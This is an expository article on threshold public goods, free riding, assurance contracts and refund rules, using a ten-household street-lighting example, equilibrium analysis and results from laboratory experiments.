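# Threshold public goods, provision-point mechanisms and assurance contracts

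## What a threshold public good is and why people promise conditionally

A threshold public good is a good open to everyone that is provided only if contributions reach a set amount, which economists also call the provision point. For example, a town that raises only half the price of a bridge gets no bridge. People who want such a good often promise to pay on a condition ("I will give $100 if enough others do"), and much of the research on threshold goods is about when these promises succeed. Fundraisers use them, and so do states when they write treaties that bind no one until enough states have joined. Some proposals for slowing the development of advanced AI take the same form.

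The public good is an older and broader idea than the threshold public good. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everybody else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it except at prohibitive cost. Street lighting is both, since a lamp lights the pavement even for neighbours who didn't pay, and walking under it uses up none of the light. Fish in the sea are hard to fence off, but they are rival because a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. A theatre performance is non-rival in that one more spectator takes nothing from the rest, but it is excludable because the theatre can turn people away at the door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the economist Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing the theory into modern economics, although its origins are older.

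Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. In *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity sets out the conditions that invite it: what each person receives depends mainly on what others give, contributing probably costs a person more than they get back from their own contribution, and one person's decision hardly affects anyone else's. Each person can then reason that if the others produce the good, they will benefit anyway, and if the others don't, one contribution won't be enough to produce it. Either way, it seems better to keep the money. If some people pay regardless, the rest ride free. If everyone reasons this way, the good is never produced, so there is a free rider problem but no free riders, because there is no good to enjoy.

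### Goods that come in lumps

Some public goods grow a little with each contribution, while threshold public goods are provided in full or not at all. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of a book by the philosopher David Schmidtz, calls the first type "continuous" and the second "lumpy". Its examples come from an imaginary town called Spoonerville. The town can have any amount of parkland, and each extra acre is worth something. It can have one welcome sign on the main road or none, because two-thirds of a sign is worth nothing.

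Suppose ten households live on a dark street. Each would value street lighting at $150, and the lighting costs $800. An organiser asks each household to pledge $100, so the scheme needs eight pledges. Together the households value the lights at $1,500, so lighting the street is efficient. Economists call an outcome efficient when no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The dark street is inefficient because if all ten households paid $80, each would be $70 better off. That doesn't guarantee they will pay, though. If exactly eight households pay $100, each of them gains $50, while the two that pay nothing gain $150 each.

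### Fear and hope

Two concepts from game theory help predict what the households will do. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a person whatever the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for everyone.

To see the effect of the lump, suppose the street has only two households and each is asked for $100. Suppose also that lamps can be bought one at a time, and each $100 buys a lamp worth $75 to each household. The table shows one household's gain or loss.

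| Lamps come one at a time | Neighbour pays | Neighbour does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$50 | −$25 |
| Do not pay | +$75 | $0 |

Not paying is better by $25 in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. The only equilibrium is for neither household to pay, though both would rather both paid than neither. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with these incentives a hundred times, an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

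Now suppose the street needs a single large lamp. It costs $200 and is worth $150 to each household, and less than $200 buys nothing.

| One lamp or none | Neighbour pays | Neighbour does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$50 | −$100 |
| Do not pay | $0 | $0 |

Each household is still out of pocket by $100, and joint success still brings each $50. But now paying is best only if the neighbour pays, and otherwise keeping the money is best. So there are two equilibria, one with the lamp and one without it, and no dominant strategy. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the story behind the second name. Two hunters who have lost sight of each other can each keep after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. Each would rather have half the stag, but knows that if the other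 has gone after a hare, waiting means going home with nothing.

The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction for groups of any size in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about how much a society should save for the future. He called the many-person prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox" and a closely related game the "assurance problem". As Hammond (2008) restates it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, cooperating in the assurance problem is a person's best reply only when all the others cooperate. Otherwise holding back is better, as it always is in the isolation paradox. People in the assurance problem would therefore cooperate if they knew that everyone else was cooperating, which would not be enough in the isolation paradox, but they lack that knowledge.

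The street of ten is a mixture. Here is what one household gains or loses, according to how many of the other nine pay. (With nine or ten payers there is money left over, which the table ignores.)

| | 0 to 6 others pay | Exactly 7 others pay | 8 or 9 others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Do not pay | $0 | $0 | +$150 |

In the left-hand column, the lights don't go up whatever this household does, so paying wastes its money. In the right-hand column, they go up even if it doesn't pay, so its payment only benefits the others. Only in the middle column is the household pivotal, meaning that its own $100 decides whether the lights go up, and there it does better to pay. Not paying is therefore not a dominant strategy, so the street is not in a prisoner's dilemma, although it has a free rider problem. Cullity makes the same point with policing. A person might happily dodge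 the cost of a police force that millions of others support, yet join a local vigilante group if there were no police. A threshold also gives the game several stable outcomes, including one in which nobody pays.

The outer columns correspond to two motives for not contributing. A household may fear that the others will not pay and its money will be wasted, or hope that they will pay and it will get the lights free. The two motives look the same from outside because both lead the household to give nothing. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates them with a thought experiment. He imagines a town of people who would never knowingly free ride but do not know this about each other. Hope of getting the lights free plays no part in their choices, but each may still refuse to pay because they do not want to waste effort on a project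 that will fail.

### A promise with a condition

Tabarrok's example is a town on a flood plain. A dike six feet high will hold the river, and anything lower is useless. A resident who stays home gets 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't. A resident who helps gets 900 if the others help and loses 100 if they don't. Staying home is therefore better by 50 if the others help and by 100 if they don't.

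Then the mayor announces that volunteers should gather at the town hall, and that work will begin only if enough of them come to reach six feet. Volunteers no longer risk losing 100, because they can go home if too few others come. This is a conditional pledge, a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others make it too. It addresses the fear that too few others will contribute. On the dark street, the organiser would collect the $100 only once eight households had pledged, which turns the −$100 in the left-hand column into zero. The river sets the six-foot threshold and the mayor cannot lower it, whereas the organiser on the street chooses the size of the pledge and therefore the number of households needed. A natural threshold may also not be known exactly, while a contract's threshold always is.

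The promise does not remove the hope of free riding. A resident who expects the dike to be built anyway still gets 950 by staying at home and only 900 by working on the embankment. So the mayor in the example now announces that the town will build only if everyone agrees to help. Staying at home then always brings 0, while volunteering never brings less and brings more if all the others volunteer. Volunteering is only weakly dominant, however, so the equilibrium in which the dike is not built remains. If walking to the town hall takes any effort, a resident who expects even one neighbour to stay away has a reason to stay away too.

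A rule of unanimity has a more practical weakness: it gives every person a veto. In the example all ten households want the lights, but a real organiser would not know that. Some people are what Schmidtz called "honest holdouts", who do not want the good at the price asked. Klosko (1992), a political theorist reviewing the same book, asked what would stop a person who does want it from posing as one of them. If the project needs everybody, refusing gives such a person a great deal of leverage. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* adds that the pretence is most rewarding when the organiser can come back with a second contract that leaves the refusers out. It also suggests a remedy, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, though that works only if people believe the organiser will really abandon the project. Klosko also worried that in large societies nobody could often tell whether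 a given individual had contributed. These objections seem strong enough to explain why a sensible organiser would ask for eight households out of ten. But the margin that protects the scheme from one stubborn neighbour also lets two households ride free.

*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) tested a separate remedy for each motive for not contributing. A money-back guarantee addressed fear by promising contributors that they would lose nothing if the group effort failed. A "fair share" rule addressed the hope of free-riding by making everyone contribute if it succeeded. Across three replications, the guarantee did no better than the dilemma with neither rule, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. The researchers had expected something like this, because people who trust a guarantee expect the effort to succeed, which gives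 them a reason to keep their money. Subjects' reported expectations gave this explanation some support, though the researchers thought it was incomplete. The result is discouraging for conditional promises, but an organiser who cannot make people pay cannot use the fair-share rule instead.

Refunds also don't address the dislike of being a "sucker". Cullity describes this as the dislike of being the contributor on whose money others free-ride. It can keep people from giving even when giving would leave them better off. A household that pays $100 for the lights and comes out $50 ahead may still resent that the house next door paid nothing and came out $150 ahead.

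### From Hume's meadow to crowdfunding

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* had described most of the problem by 1740. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, Hume observed, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. In modern terms, each of them is pivotal. He thought a thousand people could never manage it, because they would find it hard to agree on so complicated a design and harder to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". His solution was government, which builds bridges and opens harbours. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs is meant to put a thousand people in the position of the two neighbours.

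The contract itself came much later. Tabarrok names Brubaker (1975), in *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?*, as an early proponent of using such agreements to pay for public goods. The term "assurance contract" became common largely through Schmidtz. His dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988), argued that these contracts could raise far more in voluntary contributions than the standard theories predicted, but left open whether switching from compulsory methods would be worth the trouble. His book *The Limits of Government* (1991) used the example of a project to fund AIDS research. A signatory's pledge would be enforceable only if the rest of the group pledged enough to make the project worth that signatory's money. Klosko called this the book's main innovation on the subject, and "in essence a money-back guarantee".

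Most people now encounter the idea through all-or-nothing crowdfunding on websites such as Kickstarter. A project's founder sets a target, keeps the money if donations reach it, and returns every donation if they fall short. Hudik and Chovanculiak (2018), in *Private provision of public goods via crowdfunding*, argue that the technology eases the fear of wasted money and the temptation to free ride, and also cuts the cost of organising strangers, which was part of Hume's difficulty. Tabarrok is more reserved about free riding. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*, written after crowdfunding had raised billions of dollars, he thought it had solved the assurance problem, since donors need not worry about wasting their money. It had not fully solved free riding, because a person who expects a campaign to reach its target without their help can still leave others to pay.

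## Why a threshold creates several stable outcomes

Each of the ten households on the dark street values the lights at $150, and the lights go up if at least eight households pay $100. Households decide independently and at the same time. If the organiser offers no conditional pledge, a household that pays loses its $100 when too few others pay. We can find the stable outcomes by checking, for each possible number of payers, whether any household would gain by changing only its own choice.

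| Households paying | Who would gain by changing | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, since a lone payer loses $100 | Yes |
| 1 to 6 | Any payer, by keeping $100 that buys nothing | No |
| 7 | Any payer, for the same reason, and any non-payer, since an eighth $100 brings lights worth $150 | No |
| 8 | Nobody: a payer who stops saves $100 but loses $150, and a ninth payment buys nothing | Yes |
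| 9 or 10 | Any payer, since the lights go up anyway | No |

There are 45 ways to pick eight households out of ten, so the street has 45 equilibria with lights and one without. Nine payers is not an equilibrium, because each of the nine would save $100 by dropping out and leaving the other eight to fund the lights. If one drops out, the remaining eight are in equilibrium. If two drop out at once, the street gets no lights and the remaining seven lose $700 between them.

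### Yes-or-no contributions

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) gives the general version of this game. Each of n people chooses whether to contribute a fixed amount c, and if at least w of them do, everybody receives a good worth V. The contribution c is less than V, and w is more than one but less than n. One variant refunds contributions when the project fails. Without the refund, there are two kinds of equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Either nobody contributes or exactly w people do, as in the street example. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) explains that both are strict equilibria, which means that anyone who changed course alone would end up worse off, whether the street is dark or lit.

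The 45 successful equilibria have a drawback, which is that the households must somehow know which eight of them are to pay. Ten identical households that have not spoken to one another have no way of sorting themselves into payers and non-payers. So Palfrey and Rosenthal also looked at mixed equilibria, in which people contribute with some probability p. A person will only leave the matter to chance if paying and not paying are equally good. Paying costs c for certain, and it changes the outcome only if exactly w−1 of the other n−1 people pay. In a mixed equilibrium where everyone uses the same p, the chance of being pivotal times the value must therefore equal the cost:

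C(n−1, w−1) × p^(w−1) × (1−p)^(n−w) × V = c

The first term is the number of ways to choose w−1 payers from the n−1 others. The second is the chance that all those chosen pay, and the third is the chance that none of the remaining n−w pays.

For the street, the left side is 36 × p^7 × (1−p)^2 × $150. If each household pays with probability 0.5, this is about $11, because too few of the others are likely to pay. At 0.9 it is about $26, because the others will often reach the threshold without an extra payer. It peaks at about $46, when p = (w−1)/(n−1), which is 7/9 here. Since a payment costs $100, the street has no equilibrium in which all ten households pay with the same probability strictly between 0 and 1. Each household would have to value the lights at about $327 or more for one to exist.

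Lopsided mixtures are still possible. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, give a formula for the case where the good is provided only if everyone who might pay does. On the street, this gives an equilibrium in which two households never pay and each of the other eight pays with a chance of about 94%. The lights then go up about 63% of the time, and the eight gain nothing on average. This equilibrium also requires the households to know which two never pay.

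When the cost of contributing is low enough relative to the value of the good, there are two symmetric mixed equilibria, in which everyone contributes with the same probability p. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give an example with four people, a threshold of two and a cost equal to a fifth of the good's value to each person. If that value is $150, each contribution is $30. The two equilibrium values of p are about 8% and 69%, and nobody paying is a third equilibrium. The group gets the good about 91% of the time when p is 69%, and about 3% of the time when p is 8%.

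Only the higher of the two mixtures is stable. If the contribution rate rises a little above 69%, each person becomes less likely to be pivotal, so paying is no longer worth $30 and contributions fall back. A small rise above 8% instead makes each person more likely to be pivotal, which draws in more payers. The lower mixture is therefore a tipping point between a group that gives nothing and a group that gives often.

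### Contributions of any size

Most fundraisers let people choose how much to give. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) describe the equilibria in this case. Giving nothing is still the best reply if everybody else gives nothing and no one person can afford the whole cost. Every division of the cost that adds up exactly to the target is also an equilibrium, provided nobody pays more than the good is worth to them. In the street example, one such division is $80 from each household. Another is $130 from six households, $20 from a seventh and nothing from the other three. Each payer is pivotal in both cases, since taking back even a dollar would leave the total short. There are infinitely many of these divisions, compared with 45 when each household could only pay $100 or nothing.

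When households can choose how much to give, ten identical households can each give $80 and raise exactly $800. This was impossible when each could give only $100 or nothing.

### Who pays, and whether anybody does

Dufwenberg and Patel separate two problems. The efficiency problem is that nobody may contribute, although everyone would prefer to have the good. The coordination problem is that there are many ways to succeed, and people may not settle on the same one. They illustrate both with an email from a boss who needs exactly two volunteers to serve as union representatives. All the staff want representatives, but each hesitates to volunteer.

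Assurance that others will pay helps with the first problem but not with the second, which is deciding who pays. Dufwenberg and Patel asked whether reciprocity, the desire to be kind to people who are kind to you, could settle this. By itself it cannot, because once exactly enough people have volunteered, someone who stayed out cannot repay them by volunteering too, since one more volunteer would not benefit anyone. Reciprocity can help if extra volunteers reduce the burden on the others. In a three-person example that needs two volunteers, if two people care enough about repaying each other, the only strict equilibrium is for those two to volunteer and the third to stay out.

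*Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) attributes the poor record of groups in experiments to the second problem, an inability to agree on how to split the cost. Cadsby and Maynes saw signs of this in their groups, which often reached an equilibrium and then abandoned it, especially when the shares were unequal, presumably because some players were trying to make others pay more. Even with refunds, groups often raise too little or too much. *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision* (Li, Anderson and Swallow, 2012) reports that in earlier experiments with refunds but no rebates, contributions met the target exactly in 54% of rounds in one study and 34% in another.

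### Which outcome people reach

A threshold adds better equilibria to a public good game, but players still have to coordinate on one. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports an experiment in which people played only once. Players often failed to coordinate, and thresholds that the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often did harm.

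Payoff dominance is the idea that people will avoid an equilibrium if another one is better for all of them. In the street example, this rules out the equilibrium in which the street stays dark, since lighting it gains the payers $50 each and the others $150. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* starts from the general result that the group provides the good efficiently in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for everyone. But payoff dominance doesn't determine which of the 45 equilibria with a lit street will occur, because moving from one to another always makes some household worse off. It also assumes that each household trusts the others to reason in the same way.

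The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a requirement of symmetry, that identical players follow identical strategies. As Bolle and Spiller apply the theory, the group plays the best symmetric equilibrium. This removes the question of who pays, but for the street with yes-or-no contributions there is no symmetric mixed equilibrium, so the only symmetric equilibrium is the one where nobody pays.

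Risk dominance starts from uncertainty about what others will do. Suppose each of eight households thinks that each of the other seven has an independent 50% chance of paying. The chance that all seven pay is then 1 in 128, so paying $100 brings an expected benefit of about $1.17. Even if the other seven would either all pay or all refuse, a household would expect to gain from paying only if it thought they were more than two-thirds likely to pay. This argument assumes that people have no better estimate of each other's behaviour than even odds.

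Attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium a group reaches. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) models populations that learn over time. Sufficiently risk-seeking learners reach an equilibrium with a very high payoff, while sufficiently risk-averse learners reach the one whose action guarantees the most in the worst case. In the street example, that action would be keeping the money.

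Bolle and Spiller tested these theories on 160 people in groups of four, with new partners every round. Half played the ordinary game, in which contributing cost 40% of the benefit. The other half played its mirror image, in which contributing earned money but enough contributions harmed everyone. In the ordinary game, risk dominance predicted no contributions whenever the group needed more than one contributor. People contributed about half the time when the group needed two, and about three-quarters of the time when it needed all four, rising to 90% in later rounds. The symmetric theory did much better, and its equilibrium accounted for about half of the behaviour across the later rounds of both versions. Almost nobody seems to have played the efficient but unequal arrangement in which only certain players contribute.

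*Cooperation against all predictions* (Bolle and Spiller, 2021) tested four games in which all four players had to cooperate. Three theories of equilibrium selection predicted that nobody would cooperate, yet people cooperated between 70.3% and 99.7% of the time. In some earlier experiments people had tended not to cooperate, and cooperation may be easier when everyone must contribute, because there is no dispute over who pays. Still, the results suggest that fear of wasting money deters small groups less than risk dominance implies.

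Fear seems to matter more when the gain is small. In some of Cadsby and Maynes's experiments, ten people with ten tokens each had to raise 50 tokens, without a refund, and could give any amount. When success paid each person 7.5 tokens, an equal share of 5 tokens was two-thirds of the reward, the same ratio as the street's $100 to $150. Two groups played that game for 25 rounds, and neither reached the target. When success paid 30 tokens, one group reached the target 11 times and another only once, so groups playing under the same rules can get very different results. In the less successful group, one player never gave anything and another gave almost nothing.

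Players can also choose among the outcomes by looking for what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out from the rest. Equal shares are the obvious candidate. In Cadsby and Maynes's experiments, giving rose when players could contribute any amount, and the researchers credited the equal split that this made possible. Among the groups that ended up near the target, 45% of players gave exactly an equal share in the first round, but only 24% did so in the last five rounds. No group ever had all ten players giving an equal share in the same round. Equal shares also depend on people knowing the target and the number of contributors, and on everybody valuing the good at more than the share. A household that values the lights at $60 would lose by paying $80, so the equal split would not be an equilibrium.

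### Talking first

The households could also meet and draw up a list of eight contributors. Once they expect each other to keep to it, nobody on the list gains by dropping out. In a prisoner's dilemma, every party would gain by breaking such an agreement, so talk without enforcement should help little there. With a threshold, the difficulty is agreeing on one list, since each household would rather be left off.

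In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (1991), Palfrey and Rosenthal let players send a yes-or-no message before deciding whether to contribute. Each group had three members and needed two contributors, and each player's cost of contributing was private. Players paid close attention to the messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent, and the results were mixed. *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (2015) compared yes-or-no messages, numerical messages and open text chat, again in groups of three with private costs. Only chat brought significant gains, and groups that used it did as well as theory allowed. These results may not carry over to groups as large as a town.

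Talk can also be self-serving. A household that values the lights highly may do better by sounding indifferent, so that others pay. In the model in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang, 2020), people know only their own values and are not bound by what they say, and their talk about a public good conveys no information in any equilibrium.

### Private values and larger groups

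So far every household has known what the lights are worth to the others. If each knows only its own value, it must estimate its chance of being pivotal from a guess about its neighbours. The natural rule is to pay if its value times that chance exceeds the $100 payment, which means paying only above some cut-off value. Suppose each household's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $300, still averaging $150. For all ten to use the same cut-off, a household at the cut-off must break even. But its expected benefit is never more than about $24, so the only symmetric equilibrium is once again that nobody pays and the lights are not provided. Private values don't generally give a single prediction, though. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) describe "a profusion of equilibria" even with two players.

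A larger group makes the problem worse if people cannot coordinate on who pays. The next table keeps the value at $150 and the threshold at 80% of households. It shows the best case, in which p is set to maximize the chance of being pivotal.

| Households | Payers needed | Highest chance of being pivotal | Expected benefit of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 31% | $46 |
| 100 | 80 | 10% | $15 |
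| 1,000 | 800 | 3% | $5 |

This is why Palfrey and Rosenthal found that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups. The equilibria in which exactly 80 of 100 households pay remain, and in each of them every payer is certain to be pivotal. But there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose the 80, and a household that is even slightly unsure which 80 will pay can't count on being pivotal.

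Nöldeke and Peña considered a fixed threshold and a growing group. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each is less willing to contribute. They proved that the second effect is stronger in the best symmetric equilibrium, so both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows. If six contributors are needed and contributing costs one-fifth of the good's value, this equilibrium disappears once the group exceeds 22. If the cost is low enough, the equilibrium exists however large the group gets, and the chance of success levels off above zero.

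A similar result holds when everyone must agree. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a group that makes a yes-or-no decision by unanimity, where each member's gain or loss is private. It proves that, under mild conditions, the chance of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows. This happens even in one example where everybody knows that "yes" is efficient. The result strengthens the objection that under unanimity, honest or dishonest holdouts can block an efficient decision.

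In experiments, people don't give up as fast as the theory predicts. Bolle and Spiller note that in earlier experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough, the chance of success did not fall with group size. In their own experiments, people who had just been pivotal were more likely to contribute in the next round, although they had new partners and so no good reason to expect to be pivotal again.

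The largest departure from the theory comes from Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*. Students in groups of six offered on average 64% of what the good was worth to them, while students in a group of 50 offered 110%. The groups differed in more than size, because the large group was a whole class playing once for four times the money, and the small groups were volunteers who expected further rounds. The students did not know the target, so they could not work out an equal share or their chance of being pivotal. They also risked much less than the households on the street, because the experimenters promised to return every contribution if the group fell short of the target, and any excess if it reached it.

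## Refunds when the target is missed

A refund protects volunteers in the same way as a conditional pledge. On the dark street, the organiser can collect $100 from each volunteer and return it if the target is missed, or collect nothing until eight households have pledged. Either way, a household gains or loses the following amounts, depending on how many of the other nine pledge.

| | 0 to 6 others pledge | Exactly 7 others pledge | 8 or 9 others pledge |
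|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $0 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Do not pledge | $0 | $0 | +$150 |

The refund changes only the top left cell, from −$100 to $0, so pledging can no longer lose money. In the right-hand column, staying out is still $100 better than pledging.

With the refund, there are still 45 equilibria in which the street is lit, but the number in which it stays dark rises from one to 848. When six or fewer households pledge, no household can change the result alone, and because failed pledges are refunded, none has a reason to switch. Every such pattern of pledges is therefore an equilibrium.

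These equilibria, in which the lights do not go up, are weaker than the one without refunds, in which a lone payer lost $100. Suppose six households have pledged, and everyone allows for a tiny chance that any neighbour will do the opposite of what it plans. A seventh pledge gets the lights put up if exactly one of the other three outsiders joins by mistake. If two or more join by mistake, the seventh household pays for lights that would have gone up anyway, but this is far less likely. So the outsider should pledge. The same reasoning applies when nobody has pledged, since seven mistakes are more likely than eight.

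The argument fails once households expect many of their neighbours to pledge on purpose. Suppose each household pledges with the same probability p. A household will leave its choice to chance only if the expected gain from being pivotal equals the expected loss from paying needlessly:

$50 × 36p^7(1−p)^2 = $100 × [9p^8(1−p) + p^9]

Dividing both sides by $100 × p^7 leaves 18(1−p)^2 = 9p(1−p) + p^2, which gives p ≈ 0.63. The street then collects the eight or more pledges it needs for the lights only about 22% of the time, because each household hopes that eight others will pledge. Each household gains about $14 on average, compared with $70 if all ten split the cost. This equilibrium is still an improvement, since none like it existed without a refund.

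The lights are even less likely to be installed if each household knows only its own value, which again can be anywhere from $0 to $300. Households then pledge when they value the lights at more than about $135, and the lights go up about 10% of the time. Under the same assumptions without a refund, the only symmetric equilibrium is that nobody pays.

### When all ten must pledge

The organiser could instead ask every household for $80 and cancel the project unless all ten pledge. No household could then free-ride, and pledging would be weakly dominant, as in Tabarrok's example of a town whose mayor requires unanimity.

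Without the refund, a household would risk $80 to gain $70, so it would pay only if it thought there was at least a 53% chance that the other nine would all pay. If they decide independently, it would need to be about 93% confident that each of them would pay. With the refund, any chance above zero is enough. The refund also removes the equilibrium in which households pledge at random, because no household can lose by pledging for certain.

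The drawback of requiring every household to pledge is that any one of them can keep the street dark. Suppose each household has a 95% chance of pledging, independently of the others. The other 5% covers refusals, absences and lost letters. With ten households, all of them pledge about 60% of the time, and at least eight pledge about 99% of the time. With a hundred households, the chance that all of them pledge is below 1%.

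### Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem

The best-known theoretical result on refunds, from Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), concerns a game in which people offer any amount they like toward a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and otherwise returns the money. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, under a suitable definition of equilibrium, the outcomes of this game are exactly the core of the economy, which is the set of outcomes that no group of people could improve on for themselves using only their own money. On the street, this means the lights go up, the payments add up to exactly $800, and no household pays more than the lights are worth to it. Economists already knew of games that guaranteed efficient outcomes, but most were complicated and seemed to need a central authority to run them, while this one needs only someone to hold the money.

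The definition of equilibrium matters greatly, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium can still leave the street dark. If each household offers $72, the total is $80 short, and a household closing the gap alone would have to pay $152 for lights worth $150 to it. To rule out such failures, Bagnoli and Lipman started from trembling-hand perfection, a standard test of whether a choice is still best when the other players might make mistakes with some tiny probability.

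That test alone is too weak. In the example of two households and a $200 lamp worth $150 to each, the outcome where both offer nothing passes as long as the neighbour's likeliest mistake is to offer the whole $200, because adding money would then be a waste. But a household has no reason to offer $200, since it gets a refund if the project fails and loses $50 if it succeeds. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore ruled out such offers before applying the test, so that nobody makes them even by mistake. Once neither household will offer more than $150, an offer below $50 can never buy the lamp, so both offer at least $50. Either household would then gain by filling any remaining gap.

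With more households, the proof compares the probabilities of different mistakes. Suppose the offers fall short, and consider the household with the largest gap between its value and its offer. If it keeps to that offer, the lights go up only if enough neighbours give too much by mistake at the same time. By offering more, it can reduce the number of mistakes needed by one, which makes success far more likely, and it pays the extra only if the lights go up.

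The theorem covers only equilibria in which each person settles on one amount. Suppose each of the two households offers $140 one time in nine and $60 the rest of the time. An offer of $140 always buys the lamp and leaves a gain of $10. An offer of $60 leaves a gain of $90, but only when the neighbour offers $140, so it also brings $10 on average. No other offer does better, so the households are in equilibrium, and small mistakes don't upset it. Yet they go without the lamp 79% of the time, because each usually leaves the larger share to the other.

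Bagnoli and Lipman also assumed complete information, meaning that everyone knows what the light costs and what it is worth to everyone else. They called this "a very strong assumption", but argued that a little uncertainty should change little, because in the successful equilibria anyone who alone changes their contribution ends up worse off. With more uncertainty, people may give less and accept a lower chance of success.

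Efficiency also requires that the good come as a single unit. Suppose a first lamp is worth $100 to each of two people and a second is worth another $70 to each, while one lamp costs $100 and two cost $230. Both lamps are worth buying, since the second adds $140 of value for $130. But if the two people raise $230, at least one of them gives $115 or more. That person can withhold $100, and the remaining $130 still buys the first lamp. They save $100 and lose only a lamp worth $70 to them, so no equilibrium of the simple game is efficient. Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy was to collect for one lamp at a time, in successive rounds with a refund, and to use a still stricter definition of equilibrium. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) tried several units of a good in the laboratory in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, and groups did not consistently reach the core.

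### Laboratory groups with and without refunds

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker tested refunds in 1989. Groups of four had to reach a provision point of 108, 216 or 248 tokens. If they did, every member earned 0.3 for each token the group had contributed. Cadsby and Maynes report that the provision point made no apparent difference in later rounds without a refund, but that groups with a refund did much better at the medium provision point and better still at the high one.

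Bagnoli and McKee (1991) tested the theorem under conditions closer to those it assumes, with small groups, full information and a refund. In the first round, according to Rondeau and colleagues, subjects gave about 79% of what the good was worth to them. The groups hit the target exactly in 54% of rounds, compared with 3% for the medium provision point in the 1989 experiment. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, attributed the difference mainly to the treatment of contributions above the target, which were wasted in Bagnoli and McKee's experiment but bought more of the good in the earlier one. A low rate of exact hits is not necessarily a problem, because a group that overshoots still gets the good.

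Marks and Croson's own experiment bears more directly on the dark equilibria. Twelve groups of five people played 25 rounds each, always with a refund. Each person had 55 tokens, the target was 125, and everyone received the equivalent of 50 tokens if the group reached it. Out of 300 group decisions, only two were equilibria in which the group failed. So Bagnoli and Lipman seem to have been right to set these outcomes aside, at least for small groups in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory, pledging takes some effort, as it did in Tabarrok's town, so indifferent households may not bother.

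Groups in threshold experiments typically succeed only about 40 to 60% of the time, and success depends heavily on how valuable the good is. A common measure of that value is the step return, the good's total value to the group divided by its cost. The street's step return is $1,500 divided by $800, or about 1.9, and in Marks and Croson's experiment it was 2. Higher step returns bring more contributions, both in comparisons across earlier experiments and when experimenters vary the step return directly.

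Cadsby and Maynes used a different measure, the net reward, which is what each person gains if the group meets the target exactly and shares the cost equally. In the street example it is $70. The two measures usually rise together, but in the 1989 experiment the step return was 1.2 at every provision point while the net reward grew from 5.4 to 12.4. Groups with refunds did better as the net reward grew, which suggests that the step return is not all that matters. The two teams later tested the question together in *Step return versus net reward* (Cadsby, Croson and colleagues, 2008), an "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree run a study jointly. Both measures help to explain which groups succeed.

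Neither Bagnoli and McKee nor Marks and Croson ran groups without a refund for comparison, but Cadsby and Maynes did, in 45 sessions with ten people each. Some of these sessions closely resemble the street. Each player either contributed all ten tokens or none, and the good required five contributors. The table sets their results beside the success rates implied by the symmetric mixed equilibria, in which all ten players contribute with the same probability. (Where there are two such equilibria, it uses the more successful one.)

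| Reward to each player | Step return | No refund: theory | No refund: successful rounds | Refund: theory | Refund: successful rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens | 2.2 | 0% | 0 of 25; 1 of 25 | 0.1% | 4 of 25 |
| 20 tokens | 4 | 0% | 2 of 25; 3 of 14 | 34% | 8 of 25 |
| 30 tokens | 6 | 0% | 1 of 25; 2 of 25 | 62% | 10 of 25 |
| 40 tokens | 8 | 60% | 7 of 25; 9 of 25 | | Not tested |
| 85 tokens | 17 | 91% | 23 of 25 | | Not tested |

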